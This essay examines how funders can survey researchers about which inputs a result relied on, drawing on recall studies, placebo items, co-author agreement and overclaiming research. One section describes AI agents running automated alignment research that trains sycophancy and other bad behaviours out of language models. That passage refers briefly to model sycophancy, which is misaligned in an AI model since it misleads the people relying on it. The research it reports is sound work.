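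AI companies now collect similar estimates from their own staff. Anthropic has published some in the documents that accompany its new models, and they range widely. Employees have a stake in the model and can't observe how long the same work would have taken without it. A funder should treat these estimates as evidence of how helpful the tool feels until somebody compares them with measured results for the same people.

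Errors of this kind make it harder to rate software by how much work it saved, which is otherwise a natural scale. The risk is greatest for a tool that changes how people work in many small ways. The library, by contrast, replaces a specific piece of programming, so the first author may misjudge whether it saved her one week or three, but she is unlikely to be wrong that it saved her some work.

### When AI agents choose the inputs

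In all of these cases a person at least encountered the input, but that is no longer true when an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself, reads the papers and picks the software. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* describes a 2026 project of this kind, which Chen, Wen and Kirchner carried out in Anthropic's fellowship programme. They had agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour, including sycophancy, out of language models.

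For each kind of behaviour, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and the results so far, searched the web again, ranked a few possible methods, then wrote up and programmed the top one. After an automated check, it trained a small model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored the result. The best methods reduced all ten behaviours, including on a test the agents had never seen.

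If a funder asked Chen and colleagues which papers the winning method for sycophancy depended on, they couldn't answer from memory. They chose the tests, the models and the rules, but an agent chose the method and did the reading. They also couldn't have followed each method closely, because a typical search scores roughly 150 of them.

They could look up the answer in a short paper that the agent had to write before each training run, citing at least five references. The system froze this paper before any results came in, so nobody could later revise the account to fit them. Human researchers rarely have such a good record of why they tried something. But requiring a minimum number of references encourages padding. A second automated check rejected any paper that misdescribed the code or left out something needed to repeat the run. This check could expose an undisclosed dataset, but it can't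 show that a cited paper led to the method.

The agents could also extend one another's code, so a paper that shaped one agent's method might contribute to another agent's winning method without appearing in the second agent's references. Some inputs leave no trace in any project record. Claude presumably learned a great deal of alignment theory during training, and nobody can tell from a log of web searches whether a method came from there. Obliteration by incorporation is then immediate and complete, for new papers as well as old ones.

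In other ways, agents make the funder's job easier. Logs can show every paper an agent opened and every library it loaded, so the funder can tell what it used. Agents can also repeat a project without one of its inputs, which human teams almost never do. In a similar test, Chen and colleagues compared 30 searches that started from experienced human researchers' ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well.

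They cautioned that this doesn't show that human ideas are useless, since every search began with the same published research. A funder could go further and withhold one paper or one library. Chen and colleagues report a cost of roughly $4 an hour for each agent, so a full search with five agents would cost about $960, plus computing for training. One search wouldn't be enough, because results vary by chance, and the method works only where a test can score the outcome. The funder also couldn't withhold a paper that the model had already learned in training.

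Most researchers probably have an AI assistant that writes part of their code and finds some of their reading. Even the human researchers who supplied ideas for the comparison could use AI to search for papers, as long as the concept was their own. A survey should therefore ask who chose each input, and let respondents answer that their assistant did and they don't know why.

### Which inputs lose the most

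Researchers are probably most likely to forget conversations and methods that their team tried early and then abandoned. They tend to remember using everyday software, even when they can't say how much they used it. They most often overlook established theory, the software beneath the tools they use directly, and increasingly whatever an agent selected. They can also misjudge how much an input helped, which is less predictable. For example, they can give too little credit to a remark that changed the direction of a project, or credit a pleasant tool with saving time when it didn't.

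Respondents are unlikely to forget or overlook the sparse autoencoders in the sycophancy finding, because the team chose them deliberately, argued about which set to use, and named them in the paper. The autoencoders may deserve their high ratings, but part of their lead comes from other inputs being forgotten or never noticed, and so never rated. A list of names would remind respondents of the library and perhaps the lunch, but not of a theory they absorbed from a tutorial and have never thought of as somebody's work.

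## Credit to recent, famous and personal sources

Besides leaving out inputs they've forgotten, respondents can give too much credit to inputs that come to mind easily. Ease of recall is often a good guide, since people tend to remember important things better. It is less reliable when an input is memorable for another reason, such as being recent, being famous, or coming from someone the researcher knows.

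### Recent or habitual

Bernard, Killworth and Sailer, in *Informant Accuracy in Social Network Data V*, tested how much recency helps people remember whom they dealt with. They used an early electronic messaging system for scientists, which logged who wrote to whom. Between December 1978 and April 1979, the computer repeatedly prompted 57 paid volunteers to list the people they had exchanged private messages with during periods of one day to a month, some of which reached back two months.

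On average, the volunteers had exchanged messages with six people but listed 2.5. They left out about two thirds of their contacts, and about 30% of the people they listed were not contacts. More than half the time, they misidentified the person they had dealt with most.

Recency made surprisingly little difference. The length of the period and the time since it ended explained at most 14% of the variation in errors, even in the most flexible analysis. Answers were worst for a single day two or four weeks earlier and slightly better for a single day two months earlier, though the improvement could have been chance. Several volunteers explained that for such distant days they listed the people they usually talked to.

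Recall improved more when volunteers hadn't used the system since the period they were asked about. For their last session, the error rate in naming their most frequent contact fell from about 55% to 37%. These answers were more accurate even when Bernard and colleagues compared them with answers about periods of the same length and age. So a funder should probably survey the sycophancy finding's first author before she starts a similar project with the same people, because afterwards she may mix up who helped with which. But even volunteers who had logged off no more than 20 minutes earlier got their most frequent contact wrong about a third of the time.

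*The Problem of Informant Accuracy* (Bernard, Killworth and colleagues, 1984) reviewed seven such experiments, which also covered ham radio operators, two offices and a fraternity. People recalled or predicted less than half of their communications. The three researchers who ran the experiments had concluded that what people say about their communications does not usefully resemble what they do.

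That is too strong. The same review describes a study of 20 regulars at a Manhattan doughnut shop, in which reported and observed conversations correlated at 0.69. Most messages are also trivial, and a researcher can forget those without forgetting an input. Bernard and colleagues did find that asking about the importance of contacts worked no better than asking who people had talked to, but they had no record of which contacts had changed anyone's work.

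Freeman, Romney and Freeman (1987), in *Cognitive Structure and Informant Accuracy*, found that when people recalled who had been at a meeting, they were better at naming the usual attenders than the actual ones. The researchers explained this by how people organise memories, and used the same principles to predict which kinds of errors different people would make. If they are right, people remember what usually happens better than what happened recently. The messaging volunteers did much the same when they fell back on their usual contacts.

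Rubinova and colleagues re-analysed five studies in which people recalled one of several similar events. Participants recalled the first and last events best, and often assigned details to the wrong event.

The first author may therefore remember her first conversation about sycophancy with the colleague and the one just before she submitted the paper, but forget the ones in between. She may also credit him with a remark that came from a visitor, because she usually has lunch with him. This could happen even if the visitor's advice was more recent, so funders who worry only about recent inputs getting too much credit would miss it.

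A different error affects surveys that limit how old an input can be. People tend to remember past events as more recent than they were, so researchers asked about the last three years will probably include some inputs that are four years old.

### Fame

There is less evidence about fame. In one experiment, showing respondents citation counts barely changed how much influence they reported, but they were given the names of the papers, so the experiment couldn't test whether famous papers come to mind more easily.

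Fame may matter more in unprompted questions. People tend to forget names faster than ideas, so a researcher may remember an idea but attach the best-known name associated with it. The first author might have learned about superposition from a student's talk but list the famous paper instead. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens in research. The error would be fairly harmless if the funder wants to credit the theory, but not if it wants to know whether talks are worth paying for.

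### Colleagues down the hall

The best evidence on personal ties comes from the 2018 survey in which Teplitskiy and colleagues asked authors about two references in their own papers. *Being together in place as a catalyst for scientific advance* (Duede, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2023) combined the answers with the addresses of the people involved. It used 12,309 ratings of influence and again compared references rated by the same author, this time a local one with a distant one.

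References from the author's own institution scored about 0.76 points higher for reported influence, with a 95% interval from 0.50 to 1.03. Extremely famous sources scored only about half a point higher.

The estimate rests on only about 2% of the references, roughly 250, which came from the author's own institution. References from elsewhere in the same city scored 0.60 points higher, close enough to 0.76 that the difference could be chance. Living near people may be what matters, rather than sharing an employer with them.

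Duede and colleagues also report that sharing an institution multiplied the odds of a rating one point higher by 14.7. This figure applies only to papers on completely unrelated subjects. They measured how similar two papers were by turning each title and abstract into a list of numbers and comparing the lists, with 1 for the closest match. In their model, sharing an institution multiplies the odds by

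exp(2.686 − 2.132 × similarity).

This gives 14.7 at a similarity of 0, but about 2.6 at 0.82, the average in the survey. The second figure is still a large effect and is much more typical.

Their finding that colleagues in the same department have less influence is harder to trust. In the data, 15% of references are marked as coming from the author's department, but only 2% as coming from elsewhere in the institution. The published correlation with distance implies that these "same department" papers were only about 500 km closer than the others, when the average distance was almost 5,800 km. Many of them were presumably from departments with the same name at other universities.

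Respondents also said how they had found each reference, and could tick several answers. The odds in the table come from the model's coefficients and compare references found in a given way with otherwise similar references not found that way.

| How the author found the reference | Share of references | Odds of a rating one point higher |
|---|---|---|
| Knew its author personally | 14% | × 2.2 |
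| At a presentation | 5% | × 1.9 |
| From a colleague | 10% | × 1.9 |
| In another paper | 25% | × 1.4 |
| By searching a database | 64% | × 1.1 |
| Not sure | 4% | × 0.7 |

Once Duede and colleagues accounted for these routes, sharing an institution had no detectable effect of its own on influence. Knowing the author was the most important of the routes. James Evans, one of the team, suggested to Axios in *Remote collaborators don't generate as many breakthrough scientific ideas* (2023) that researchers get to know each other's ideas by serving on a committee or because their children play soccer together.

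### Better help or better memories

High ratings for colleagues have at least two possible explanations. Personal contact may pass on things that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed, which settings matter and how to tell when something has gone wrong. Or it may help no more than reading does but be easier to remember. The alignment researchers who valued conversation far more than its share of their time would suggest may have been right, or they may have remembered it better because they enjoyed it.

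The proximity study can't settle this. It named the references, so respondents couldn't leave out a stranger's paper, but they still had to judge its influence about three years after publication. They also knew papers from their own institution better, by about 0.8 points on another five-point scale. Someone who knows a paper and its author well can more easily think of ways it might have helped. Earlier work by Bernard and colleagues gives some reason for suspicion, since people gave about the same answers to "who do you like?" as to "who do you talk to?" Respondents could give familiar papers too much credit without intending to favour friends, which is a separate problem when money depends on the answers.

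Some respondents wrote that their supervisor had co-authored the reference, or that they had worked with its first author on other projects. There are other explanations for crediting such a reference. A supervisor's earlier paper can motivate a whole project because the project continues it, or a researcher may have admired a paper first and then sought out its author.

The survey covered only references that made it into a paper, so how people choose what to cite could also affect the results. Authors often add papers from a database search to fill out a literature review, but they may cite a colleague's work on an unrelated subject only if they used it. Local papers would then look more influential even if contact didn't make them so.

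Some evidence that contact matters doesn't rely on anyone's memory. *Eureka moments could be less likely if scientists aren't in the room*, from Scimex, describes an analysis of 20 million papers and 4 million patent applications, which found that remote teams were less likely than teams on one site to make breakthroughs. According to Physics Magazine, the researchers took it as a sign that a work had broken new ground when later papers cited it without also citing its references.

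An expert told Science Media Centre Spain that the difference between 28% and 22% was "embarrassingly small". The study was also about people working on the same project, whereas a survey of inputs covers help from outside. The study makes it a little more plausible that contact has real benefits, but it can't show whether respondents give colleagues too much credit.

A funder could learn more from a few checks on individual results:

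- Dated notes and messages can show whether a colleague's suggestion came before the change it supposedly caused. If he sent the idea on Monday and the team rewrote its experiment on Tuesday, his credit doesn't depend on the first author's memory. Somebody has to look at the records, though. Ham radio operators usually kept logs, but they remembered their contacts no better than other people did. And a lunch that left no message may still have mattered.
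- The funder can put the same question to one random half of the respondents within days of a result and to the other half a year later. If colleagues gain credit relative to papers over the year, memory is the likely cause. If the balance stays the same, the funder has learned less, because the bias might already have been there in the first week. Asking everyone twice would need fewer people, but the first answer could influence the second.
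- Respondents can say exactly what the person supplied and whether they could have read it anywhere at the time. "He told us that this layer gives misleading results, which nobody had published" is good evidence that contact passed on something papers didn't. "She was really helpful" is not, though it might describe a skill that is hard to put into words.

The third check also identifies colleagues whose main contribution was recommending a paper. In these cases, the idea came from the paper, and the colleague saved the team from having to find the paper themselves. A funder deciding between a seminar series and a theory grant would want to record both contributions.

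### When everyone knows everyone

In a small field, it's harder to tell whether well-known people get credit for their fame, their personal ties to respondents or their help, because they are often respondents' acquaintances too. In the proximity study, only 14% of the references were by people the respondents knew personally, which left plenty of strangers' work for comparison. The share is probably much higher in a specialty where people work in the same few offices, attend the same training programmes and post on the same forums.

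The errors are also more likely to point in the same direction. In an invented example, 40 teams share an office. A woman who is there every day gives useful advice to ten of them, and a visitor gives equally useful advice to ten others. Eight of her ten teams remember her help, and six of the other 30 credit her by mistake because she's usually around. Only four teams remember the visitor. She gets 14 mentions in the survey and he gets four, for the same amount of help.

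Surveying more teams in that office wouldn't correct this, and neither would looking for agreement among them. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) presents a model that uses people's answers to estimate both how much each person knows and what the correct answers are. It could help a funder pool answers if respondents make unrelated mistakes. But people can agree on something that never happened. Bernard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people leaving restaurants that had no waiters agreed much more about what the waiters had been wearing than about what the waitresses had been wearing.

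Pooled answers may still be good evidence of who is generally important in the office, which could help a funder decide whether to keep it open. In the messaging experiment, the volunteers as a group had some idea of the broad pattern of communication, although individuals were poor at naming their own contacts. To learn what a particular result depended on, a funder should ask respondents whether they personally know the maker of each input, then check whether the ranking changes among those who don't. In a field this small, that may leave very few answers.

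## Questions that aid memory and test the answers

Survey designers can help respondents remember by asking about a single event or showing them project records. They can also test the answers by listing inputs that nobody used, asking co-authors separately, or collecting notes during the work. Each of these methods can introduce its own errors.

### One event at a time

A researcher can describe one occasion when a library helped her more easily than she can say how much it has helped overall, which requires averaging over months of work. *The critical incident technique* (Flanagan, 1954) describes a method based on this idea. An interviewer asks about one specific event and keeps asking until the account is clear and detailed. The method grew out of wartime research on selecting aircrews for the US Army Air Forces.

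The interviewer might start by asking the sycophancy finding's first author about a moment when the team changed its plans. What had they been doing until then? What made them stop, and who was there? These questions could help her remember the lunch with her colleague, which she left out when she listed inputs from memory. If she can't supply any details, the interviewer should trust the account less. But a detailed account can still be wrong, since people can sincerely remember seeing broken glass that was never there.

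A bigger problem is that respondents usually choose which event to describe, and they tend to choose a recent or dramatic one. King and Tenopir (2013), in *Linking Information Seeking Patterns with Purpose, Use, Value, and Return On Investment*, avoided this by asking academics at five American universities about the last journal article they had read, including why they read it, how they found it and where they got it.

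Because each respondent's answers were all about one article, King and Tenopir could connect them. Libraries supplied 52% of the articles, nearly two thirds of those read for research, and 77% of those read for research and found by searching. A general question about where people get their articles would not have revealed this pattern.

The method counts readings, though, and the last reading may be one of many. About 17% of the readings for research that began with a search were re-readings, as were almost 20% of the others. Nearly half of the articles also contained something the reader already knew. In those cases, the reader may have learned the idea from a colleague or a conference talk before getting the article from the library.

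The European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), which hosts free biological databases, has commissioned three surveys that show what can go wrong with this kind of question. *The value and impact of EMBL-EBI managed data resources* (Beagrie and Houghton, 2021) reports on the second, which had 4,920 usable responses. Respondents were asked which resource they had used last, whether they could have got the same data elsewhere and, if not, whether it would have been practical to recreate it. Of the 3,914 people who answered the last two questions, 58% said they could have done neither.

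Beagrie and Houghton asked about each person's last use to randomise which resource they answered about. If respondents had chosen for themselves, many would presumably have picked the resource they valued most, and the 58% would have been higher.

EMBL-EBI's *Fuelling discovery together* reports that in a separate 2024 user survey, 89% of respondents said the databases had enabled work that would otherwise have been impossible. The wording and the respondents differed, but the 89% and the 58% could both be right. Someone who used the databases for 100 tasks, and could have done 90 of them another way, can truthfully say that the databases made some work possible. The 58% is closer to what a funder needs because it concerns particular uses.

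But a question about the last use reflects frequency rather than importance, as Beagrie and Houghton noted. To estimate yearly use, they counted "more than five times a day" as 1,320 uses and "quarterly" as four. If someone uses two resources at these rates, the more frequent one is 330 times as likely to be the last one used. In AI safety, researchers would almost always name a software library rather than a theory paper.

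Their data suggest that it may not reflect frequency very well either. The table compares how often respondents said they used each of three resources with how many named it as the last one they had used. The shares of all uses are calculated from the published totals.

| Resource | Reported uses per year | Share of all uses | Named as last used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensembl (genomes) | 621,503 | 12% | Over 30% |
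| Europe PMC (research papers) | 591,977 | 11% | Just under 4% |
| UniProtKB (proteins) | 582,158 | 11% | 14% |

One possible reason is that a few very heavy users account for much of Europe PMC's total, while each person counts only once in the last column. Another is that people who had looked up a paper didn't think of that as using a data resource. Recruitment may also have contributed, because the invitation appeared on the web pages of 17 of the resources, and anyone who clicked on it there had just used that resource.

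Frontier Economics' *Open data* (2026) describes the third survey, in which the consultants asked about the resource people had used most *frequently* in the past year. They considered this more representative of the time people typically needed to find data. The change also meant that the question was about a year again, rather than a single event.

The median time to find a resource was five minutes in both surveys, but the mean rose from one hour to 16 hours, even after Frontier Economics removed extreme answers. People are unlikely to need two working days on average to find the database they use most, so a few respondents must have answered a different question, perhaps how long it took to set up their access or download everything.

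The share who could neither find nor recreate the data also seemed to rise, from 58% to 67%, but the questions had changed in other ways. People could only answer yes or no in 2021 but had four options in 2025, and the 67% includes people who could have replaced the data with significant extra time and effort. The 2021 question was about what people could have done if EMBL-EBI didn't exist, while the 2025 question was about losing access to it. Frontier Economics acknowledged that the results weren't directly comparable, but still presented them as an increase.

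It also let respondents explain how they had arrived at each time estimate, an addition worth copying. A language model sorted the explanations. For the time needed to find their usual resource, 18% were guessing, unsure or confused by the question. For the time the databases saved them each day, 38% said they had guessed or couldn't or wouldn't estimate it, and only 14% described a calculation or comparison. Questions that require people to imagine working without an input seem to produce more guesswork.

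Leaving out the admitted guesses lowered the average saving only from 2.2 hours a day to 2.1. The average could still be wrong, because only about half of the people who gave a figure explained it, and even confident respondents can be mistaken, like the developers in METR's trial who wrongly believed AI had saved them time.

For a survey about focal results, asking about the last event is probably a poor choice, because by then the team was fixing figures and answering reviewers. Designers could pick one figure from each paper at random and ask what outside work led the team to run the experiment behind it. Over many papers, this would cover early and late stages. Everyday software would still come up more often than theory, so the answers should never be the only measure of either.

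### Records as reminders

Most AI safety projects leave records that could remind respondents of what they used. The bibliography lists the work they cited, the environment file lists the software packages installed for the project and their versions, and the commit history dates each change to the code. If an AI agent did some of the work, its log may show which papers it opened. With these records in front of her, the first author wouldn't have left out the library.

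Records also over-represent the inputs that generate them. The library appears in the environment file, the sparse autoencoders in the code that downloads them, and the theory paper in the bibliography, but the lunch isn't recorded. A theory the team learned from a tutorial would be missing too. Designers can limit this bias by working in the following order.

1. Ask the unprompted question before showing any records, and save the answer so that the respondent can't revise it.
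2. Show the bibliography and a shortened list of software. An environment file may list 180 packages, most of them installed automatically because another package needed them, while the team's own code calls only 14.
3. For each item, ask whether the team used it and roughly when they first did.
4. Pick two or three large changes in the commit history, such as the week when the team deleted one experiment and started another, and ask what led to each.
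5. Ask whom the respondent talked to around those dates, and which ideas the team took for granted.

The fourth and fifth steps use the records to help people remember things the records don't contain. If the first author sees when she rewrote the main comparison, she may remember the lunch that prompted it. She may also invent a reason that fits the date, so the interviewer should accept "I don't know" as an answer.

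Suppose that among 50 teams, 20 name a shared library from memory and 15 name advice from outside the team. After they see their records, the numbers rise to 45 and 17, so the library's lead grows from five teams to 28. Most of the 25 extra teams probably used the library, since their code calls it, but nobody had a comparable record of advice. A funder who sees only the second set of answers would conclude that software matters far more than advice. Publishing both sets lets readers see how much of the gap appeared after teams saw their records.

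There seems to be little direct evidence on how much these records improve researchers' answers. Designers could measure the effect by showing the records to a random half of the respondents. Dunbar's recordings of laboratory meetings captured far more than the scientists' notebooks did, so ordinary records have large gaps. Company researchers who can't share their code could look through their records privately and report only the kinds of input they found, though they would then be answering under different conditions from everyone else.

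### Inputs that nobody used

Records and lists can lead people to credit things that played no part in their work. Survey designers can find out how often this happens by adding a placebo item to the list.

In a survey published in 2000, the economists Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Fogarty asked inventors about patents that their own patents had cited, and mixed in a placebo, a patent on similar technology that had not been cited. Researchers often treat a citation from one patent to another as a sign that the later inventor learned from the earlier one. But patent examiners and lawyers add citations too, so inventors may never have seen some of the patents that their patents cite.

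Inventors reported more familiarity and contact with the cited patents than with the placebos, so the citations carried some information. But for many cited patents, the inventors gave no sign of having learned anything. The economists concluded that citations are a noisy measure of how knowledge spreads, more useful for large groups of patents than for single ones. Without the placebos, they couldn't have told how much of the reported familiarity came from working in the same field.

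An uncited patent is an imperfect placebo, since an inventor can learn from a patent without citing it. For AI safety software, a better placebo is a real tool released just after the team finished its experiments. The team couldn't have used it, but respondents may have heard of it since and wrongly assume that they did. Datasets and papers also work, as long as no early version was circulating. The placebo should be about as well known as the other items and, like them, appear at a random place in the list.

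The placebo also allows a rough correction. Suppose that 60% of respondents credit a real input and 15% credit the placebo. Let *t* be the share who really used the input, and *f* the share of non-users who credit it anyway. If every user credits it, the reported share *p* is

*p* = *t* + (1 − *t*) × *f*,

which gives

*t* = (*p* − *f*) / (1 − *f*) = (0.60 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.15) ≈ 53%.

The correction matters more for inputs that fewer respondents credit. If 30% of respondents credit a second input, the correction lowers that share to about 18%. The first input's share goes from twice the second's to three times the second's.

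This correction is accurate only if nobody used the placebo and people wrongly credit the real input as often as they credit the placebo. The second condition is doubtful if the real input is more famous. If 30% of non-users credited the real input, the corrected share would be 43%.

The third assumption is that no user forgets the input. If a share *m* of users fail to credit it, the formula becomes

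*t* = (*p* − *f*) / (1 − *f* − *m*).

If 10% forget, this gives 0.45 / 0.75, or 60%, the same as the uncorrected figure. The forgotten uses and the false credit cancel out, so correcting only for false credit would have made the estimate worse. This is a good reason to combine placebos with a measure of forgetting, such as checking respondents' answers against their code.

With 100 respondents, chance also adds a 95% margin of roughly 12 percentage points either way to the 53%, and with 22 respondents the margin is about 25 points. If a real input gets less credit than the placebo, the formula gives a negative share. This can happen by chance when few people used the input, but a large negative result means at least one assumption is wrong. The correction applies only to the group as a whole, because it can't identify which respondents gave false credit.

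Designers shouldn't use many placebos, since long lists make people quit. In the 2021 survey of EMBL-EBI's users, 646 of 5,662 respondents got no further than the questions about how often they used each of 44 resources. Respondents may also feel tricked by placebos, especially in a small field where people talk to each other. It is fairer to tell them at the start that the list includes some things they won't have used, and this may also make them answer more carefully about the real items. Placebos can't show whether someone deliberately exaggerated the value of an input they did use. Paying people for truthful answers is one way to try to reduce such exaggeration.

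### Asking co-authors separately

If a result has several authors, designers can ask two of them the same questions and compare the answers. The two should answer before discussing the survey, because in a joint reply the junior author may go along with the senior one.

Suppose two researchers who worked on the sycophancy finding each go through a list of 20 inputs and say whether the project used them. They both say yes to the same eight and no to the same six. Of the remaining six, each says yes to three that the other says no to. They agree on 14 of the 20, or 70%, but they would have agreed on some inputs even if they had answered at random.

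Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, takes this into account. Each author said yes to 11 of the 20 inputs, or 55%. If their answers were unrelated, both would say yes 0.55 × 0.55 of the time and both would say no 0.45 × 0.45 of the time, for a total of 50.5%. Kappa is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) ≈ 0.39.

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so the authors' agreement is about 39% of the way from chance to perfect. With only 20 inputs, the estimate is very rough, and its 95% interval runs from about 0 to 0.8. Designers would need to pool answers from many pairs of co-authors to learn much.

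Kappa also depends on which inputs are on the list. Suppose the team had used nearly everything on it, so that both authors said yes to 14 inputs, each said yes to three that the other rejected, and there were none that both rejected. They would again agree on 70%, but kappa would be about −0.18, because two people who say yes to almost everything should agree even more often than that by chance. Designers should publish the four counts with kappa so that readers can tell which case applies.

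Co-authors can disagree without either being wrong. The one who wrote the code may know about a package that the first author never saw. When they disagree about whether the project used an input, one author's yes should count if a file or message supports it. If they disagree about whether the input was necessary, the disagreement is worth reporting because it shows how uncertain the answer is even among people who were there, and averaging the two answers would hide this.

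The same counts give a rough estimate of how many inputs both authors forgot. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting the marked ones in a second catch. Here the first author's list is the first catch and her co-author's is the second. Each named 11 inputs, and eight were on both lists, so the estimated total is 11 × 11 / 8, or about 15. Together they named 14, which suggests that about one input is missing from both lists.

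This assumes that their memory failures are unrelated and that they named only real inputs. The first assumption is usually too optimistic. Both authors have read their paper many times, and both are more likely to forget a chat over lunch than a dataset. When they tend to forget the same inputs, the true number of missed inputs is higher than the estimate.

For the same reason, agreement between coauthors doesn't prove that an answer is true. Two people who wrote an introduction together may both credit the theory it describes, even if neither had read the theory paper when they planned the experiment. A better test would be to ask someone outside the writing team, such as an engineer who left halfway through the project. That person knows less about the end of the project but hasn't spent months repeating the published account.

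### Notes during the project

Survey designers can avoid long gaps in memory by having teams keep a short log while they work. Once a week, one or more members could answer three questions. What did you use from outside the project for the first time? Did anything you read or heard change your plans? Where did it come from? The third question matters because people tend to remember an idea longer than its source.

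A log is most useful for inputs that leave no files and for methods the team tried and dropped. It also records the order of events before anyone knows how the project will turn out. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers had to write down the reasons for each experiment before it ran, and human teams could do the same in a sentence or two.

Records made promptly can still be wrong or incomplete. Volunteers in Bernard and colleagues' messaging experiment made mistakes even minutes after logging off, and people can't record what they never noticed.

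Weekly logs take much more of researchers' time than a single questionnaire. If three researchers each spend two minutes a week on a log for 26 weeks, they spend about 2.6 hours, compared with half an hour if each fills in one ten-minute questionnaire. Nobody knows in advance which projects will succeed, so a funder would also have to collect logs from those that fail. If 40 out of 100 projects produce a result, surveying the successful teams takes 20 hours, while logs for all 100 take 260. The considerable advantage of the logs is that they also cover the 60 abandoned projects. Having only one researcher per project keep a log reduces the total to about 87 hours, but conversations that only the other two had would often be missing.

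People will also skip entries, probably most often before deadlines, when they may be making some of their most important decisions. And keeping a log can change the work. A researcher who has to report weekly on what she used may try a tool because the funder paid for it, or cite a paper she would otherwise have forgotten.

A design that requires less work is to have a random sample of teams keep logs and give every team the questionnaire afterwards. Suppose the logs show that 20 logging teams used a shared library and 20 received useful advice from outside. In the questionnaire, 18 of the 20 library users remember the library, but only five of the 20 advice recipients remember the advice, so the recall rates are 90% and 25%. If 36 of the teams without logs mention the library and ten mention advice, dividing by these rates gives about 40 for each, which means the library's large lead would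 be due entirely to forgetting.

These numbers are invented, and real recall rates from so few teams would be very uncertain. If keeping a log helps people remember, the rates would also overstate how much the other teams recall, and the correction for advice would be too small. Giving the questionnaire to a team member who didn't keep the log would reduce this problem.

Logs are much less useful for judging how important an input was. A dataset someone downloads in week 2 may look trivial until the main result depends on it in week 20. A funder should use the log to find out what the team used and when, and wait until the end to ask how much each input mattered. The researchers can look through their log before answering that question, but only after answering the unprompted one.

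## Respondents with a stake in what they rate

Reminders and records help people who want to answer accurately, but some respondents benefit when an input gets a high rating. Suppose the sycophancy finding's first author wrote part of the library's code. One co-author used to work for the company that released the sparse autoencoders. The other is about to apply for a grant from the funder that is running the survey and paid for the theory paper. All three are friends of the colleague who made the suggestion over lunch. Such a team may be ordinary in a small field.

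A stake can raise a rating in two ways. The first author may sincerely overestimate the library, because she remembers the evenings she spent on it and never saw the work that went into the autoencoders. Or she may privately think it deserves a 2 out of 5 and write 4 to help it get funding. The rating looks the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. Reminding her of other people's work could correct a sincere mistake, but it wouldn't stop her from inflating the rating on purpose. Paying her for honesty might, though it can't correct something she already believes.

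People who built an input are probably the most likely to sincerely overestimate how much it helped, and grant applicants the most likely to exaggerate on purpose. Employees and friends of the people who built it could easily do both.

### Claims that add up to more than 100%

The classic evidence that people sincerely overestimate their own contributions comes from Ross and Sicoly (1979), in *Egocentric biases in availability and attribution*. They asked married couples how much each partner contributed to various household activities, and the partners' answers added up to more than 100%. Spouses also claimed too much responsibility for things they had no reason to boast about, such as starting arguments and messing up the house. A more likely explanation than boasting is that people notice and remember their own actions better than other people's.

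The excess was small, about 3% on average, but each spouse had only one other person to overlook. Schroeder, Caruso and Epley (2016), in *Many hands make overlooked work*, predicted that larger groups would overclaim more. In their clearest test, which Schroeder (2017) describes in *Who's Really Doing the Work?*, they randomly assigned 339 visitors to a Chicago museum to teams of three or six. Each person squeezed a handgrip with a built-in counter for a minute.

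Members' claimed shares of the squeezing added up to 104% in teams of three and 114% in teams of six. The total was 123% in six-person teams whose members rated only themselves. The average member of those teams did a sixth of the squeezing, about 17%, but claimed over 20%. Few of them probably had much reason to lie about this.

The data on academic authors are closer to a survey of inputs but harder to interpret. For *The Costs and Benefits of Undoing Egocentric Responsibility Assessments in Groups* (2006), Caruso, Epley and Bazerman emailed 484 authors of articles in organisational behaviour journals and got 197 replies. Among those who rated only themselves, first authors claimed 60% of the work on average, second authors 38% and third authors 30%. These shares add up to 128%, but this is only a rough total for three-author articles because some of these respondents wrote in larger teams.

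Schroeder gives much higher figures from a reanalysis of the same data, with totals of 205% for three-author articles and 261% for six-author articles. The analysts imputed these totals from first authors' claims, and first authors usually do the most work. If the analysts in effect multiplied each claim by the number of authors, a first author who did 40% of the work and accurately reported it would produce a total of 120% in a team of three and 240% in a team of six. The handgrip experiment is therefore better evidence that overclaiming grows with group size.

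Researchers also make such claims directly to funders. *Almost Always Unequal* (Donner and Vincent-Lamarre, 2025) analysed 46,910 such claims from applications for Canadian doctoral and postdoctoral awards. Applicants had to state their percentage share of the work on each of their publications, in steps of ten points. The agencies didn't tell them how these figures would affect their applications, and co-authors were very unlikely to see the figures. On three-author papers, first authors claimed 77% on average, second authors 41% and third authors 37%, which adds up to 155%.

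That is 27 points more than in the confidential survey, where no money was at stake. The applicants' stake may explain some of the difference, but the fields, career stages and decades also differ. The applicants also described different papers. People who apply for a very selective award may have done more than the typical second or third author, so the excess over 100% may not all be exaggeration.

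Donner and Vincent-Lamarre corrected the three averages by scaling them down to add up to 100%, which gave 50%, 26% and 24%. This works if everyone exaggerates in the same proportion. If the library's maintainers doubled their claim and the theorist didn't inflate hers, scaling would give a funder the wrong ranking of inputs.

Overclaiming can affect a survey of inputs even if no respondent built any of them. Suppose the first author divides 100 points among her own work, her co-authors' work and outside inputs. If she gives herself 60 and her co-authors 25, only 15 remain for all the inputs. Overclaiming lowers the inputs' total but doesn't necessarily change their ranking.

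Asking the makers themselves would probably be worse. In another experiment that Schroeder describes, groups of three people who all worked directly on a task claimed shares that added up to about 110%, while the total was about 120% in groups of two such people and a manager. Someone who maintains a library has usually seen even less of the sycophancy project than a manager sees of the team's work, so they have more to overlook.

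### Asking about other people first

One remedy for sincere overestimation is to have respondents consider others' contributions before rating their own. Caruso and colleagues tested this with the academic authors. For about half of the articles, picked at random, authors reported only their own share. For the rest, authors wrote down their co-authors' initials, thought about what each person had contributed, and then gave everyone's percentage. This second group claimed about 4.5 percentage points less than authors in the first group who had the same position in a team of the same size.

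Schroeder and colleagues found that members of MBA study groups claimed significantly less credit when they simply listed the other members' names before rating themselves. These members gave nobody else a percentage, so they weren't lowering their own numbers to make the total 100. Cosmos' *Work in a big team you're doing less than you think* reports that when people recalled groups they had worked in, thinking about colleagues first also removed the difference between small and large groups.

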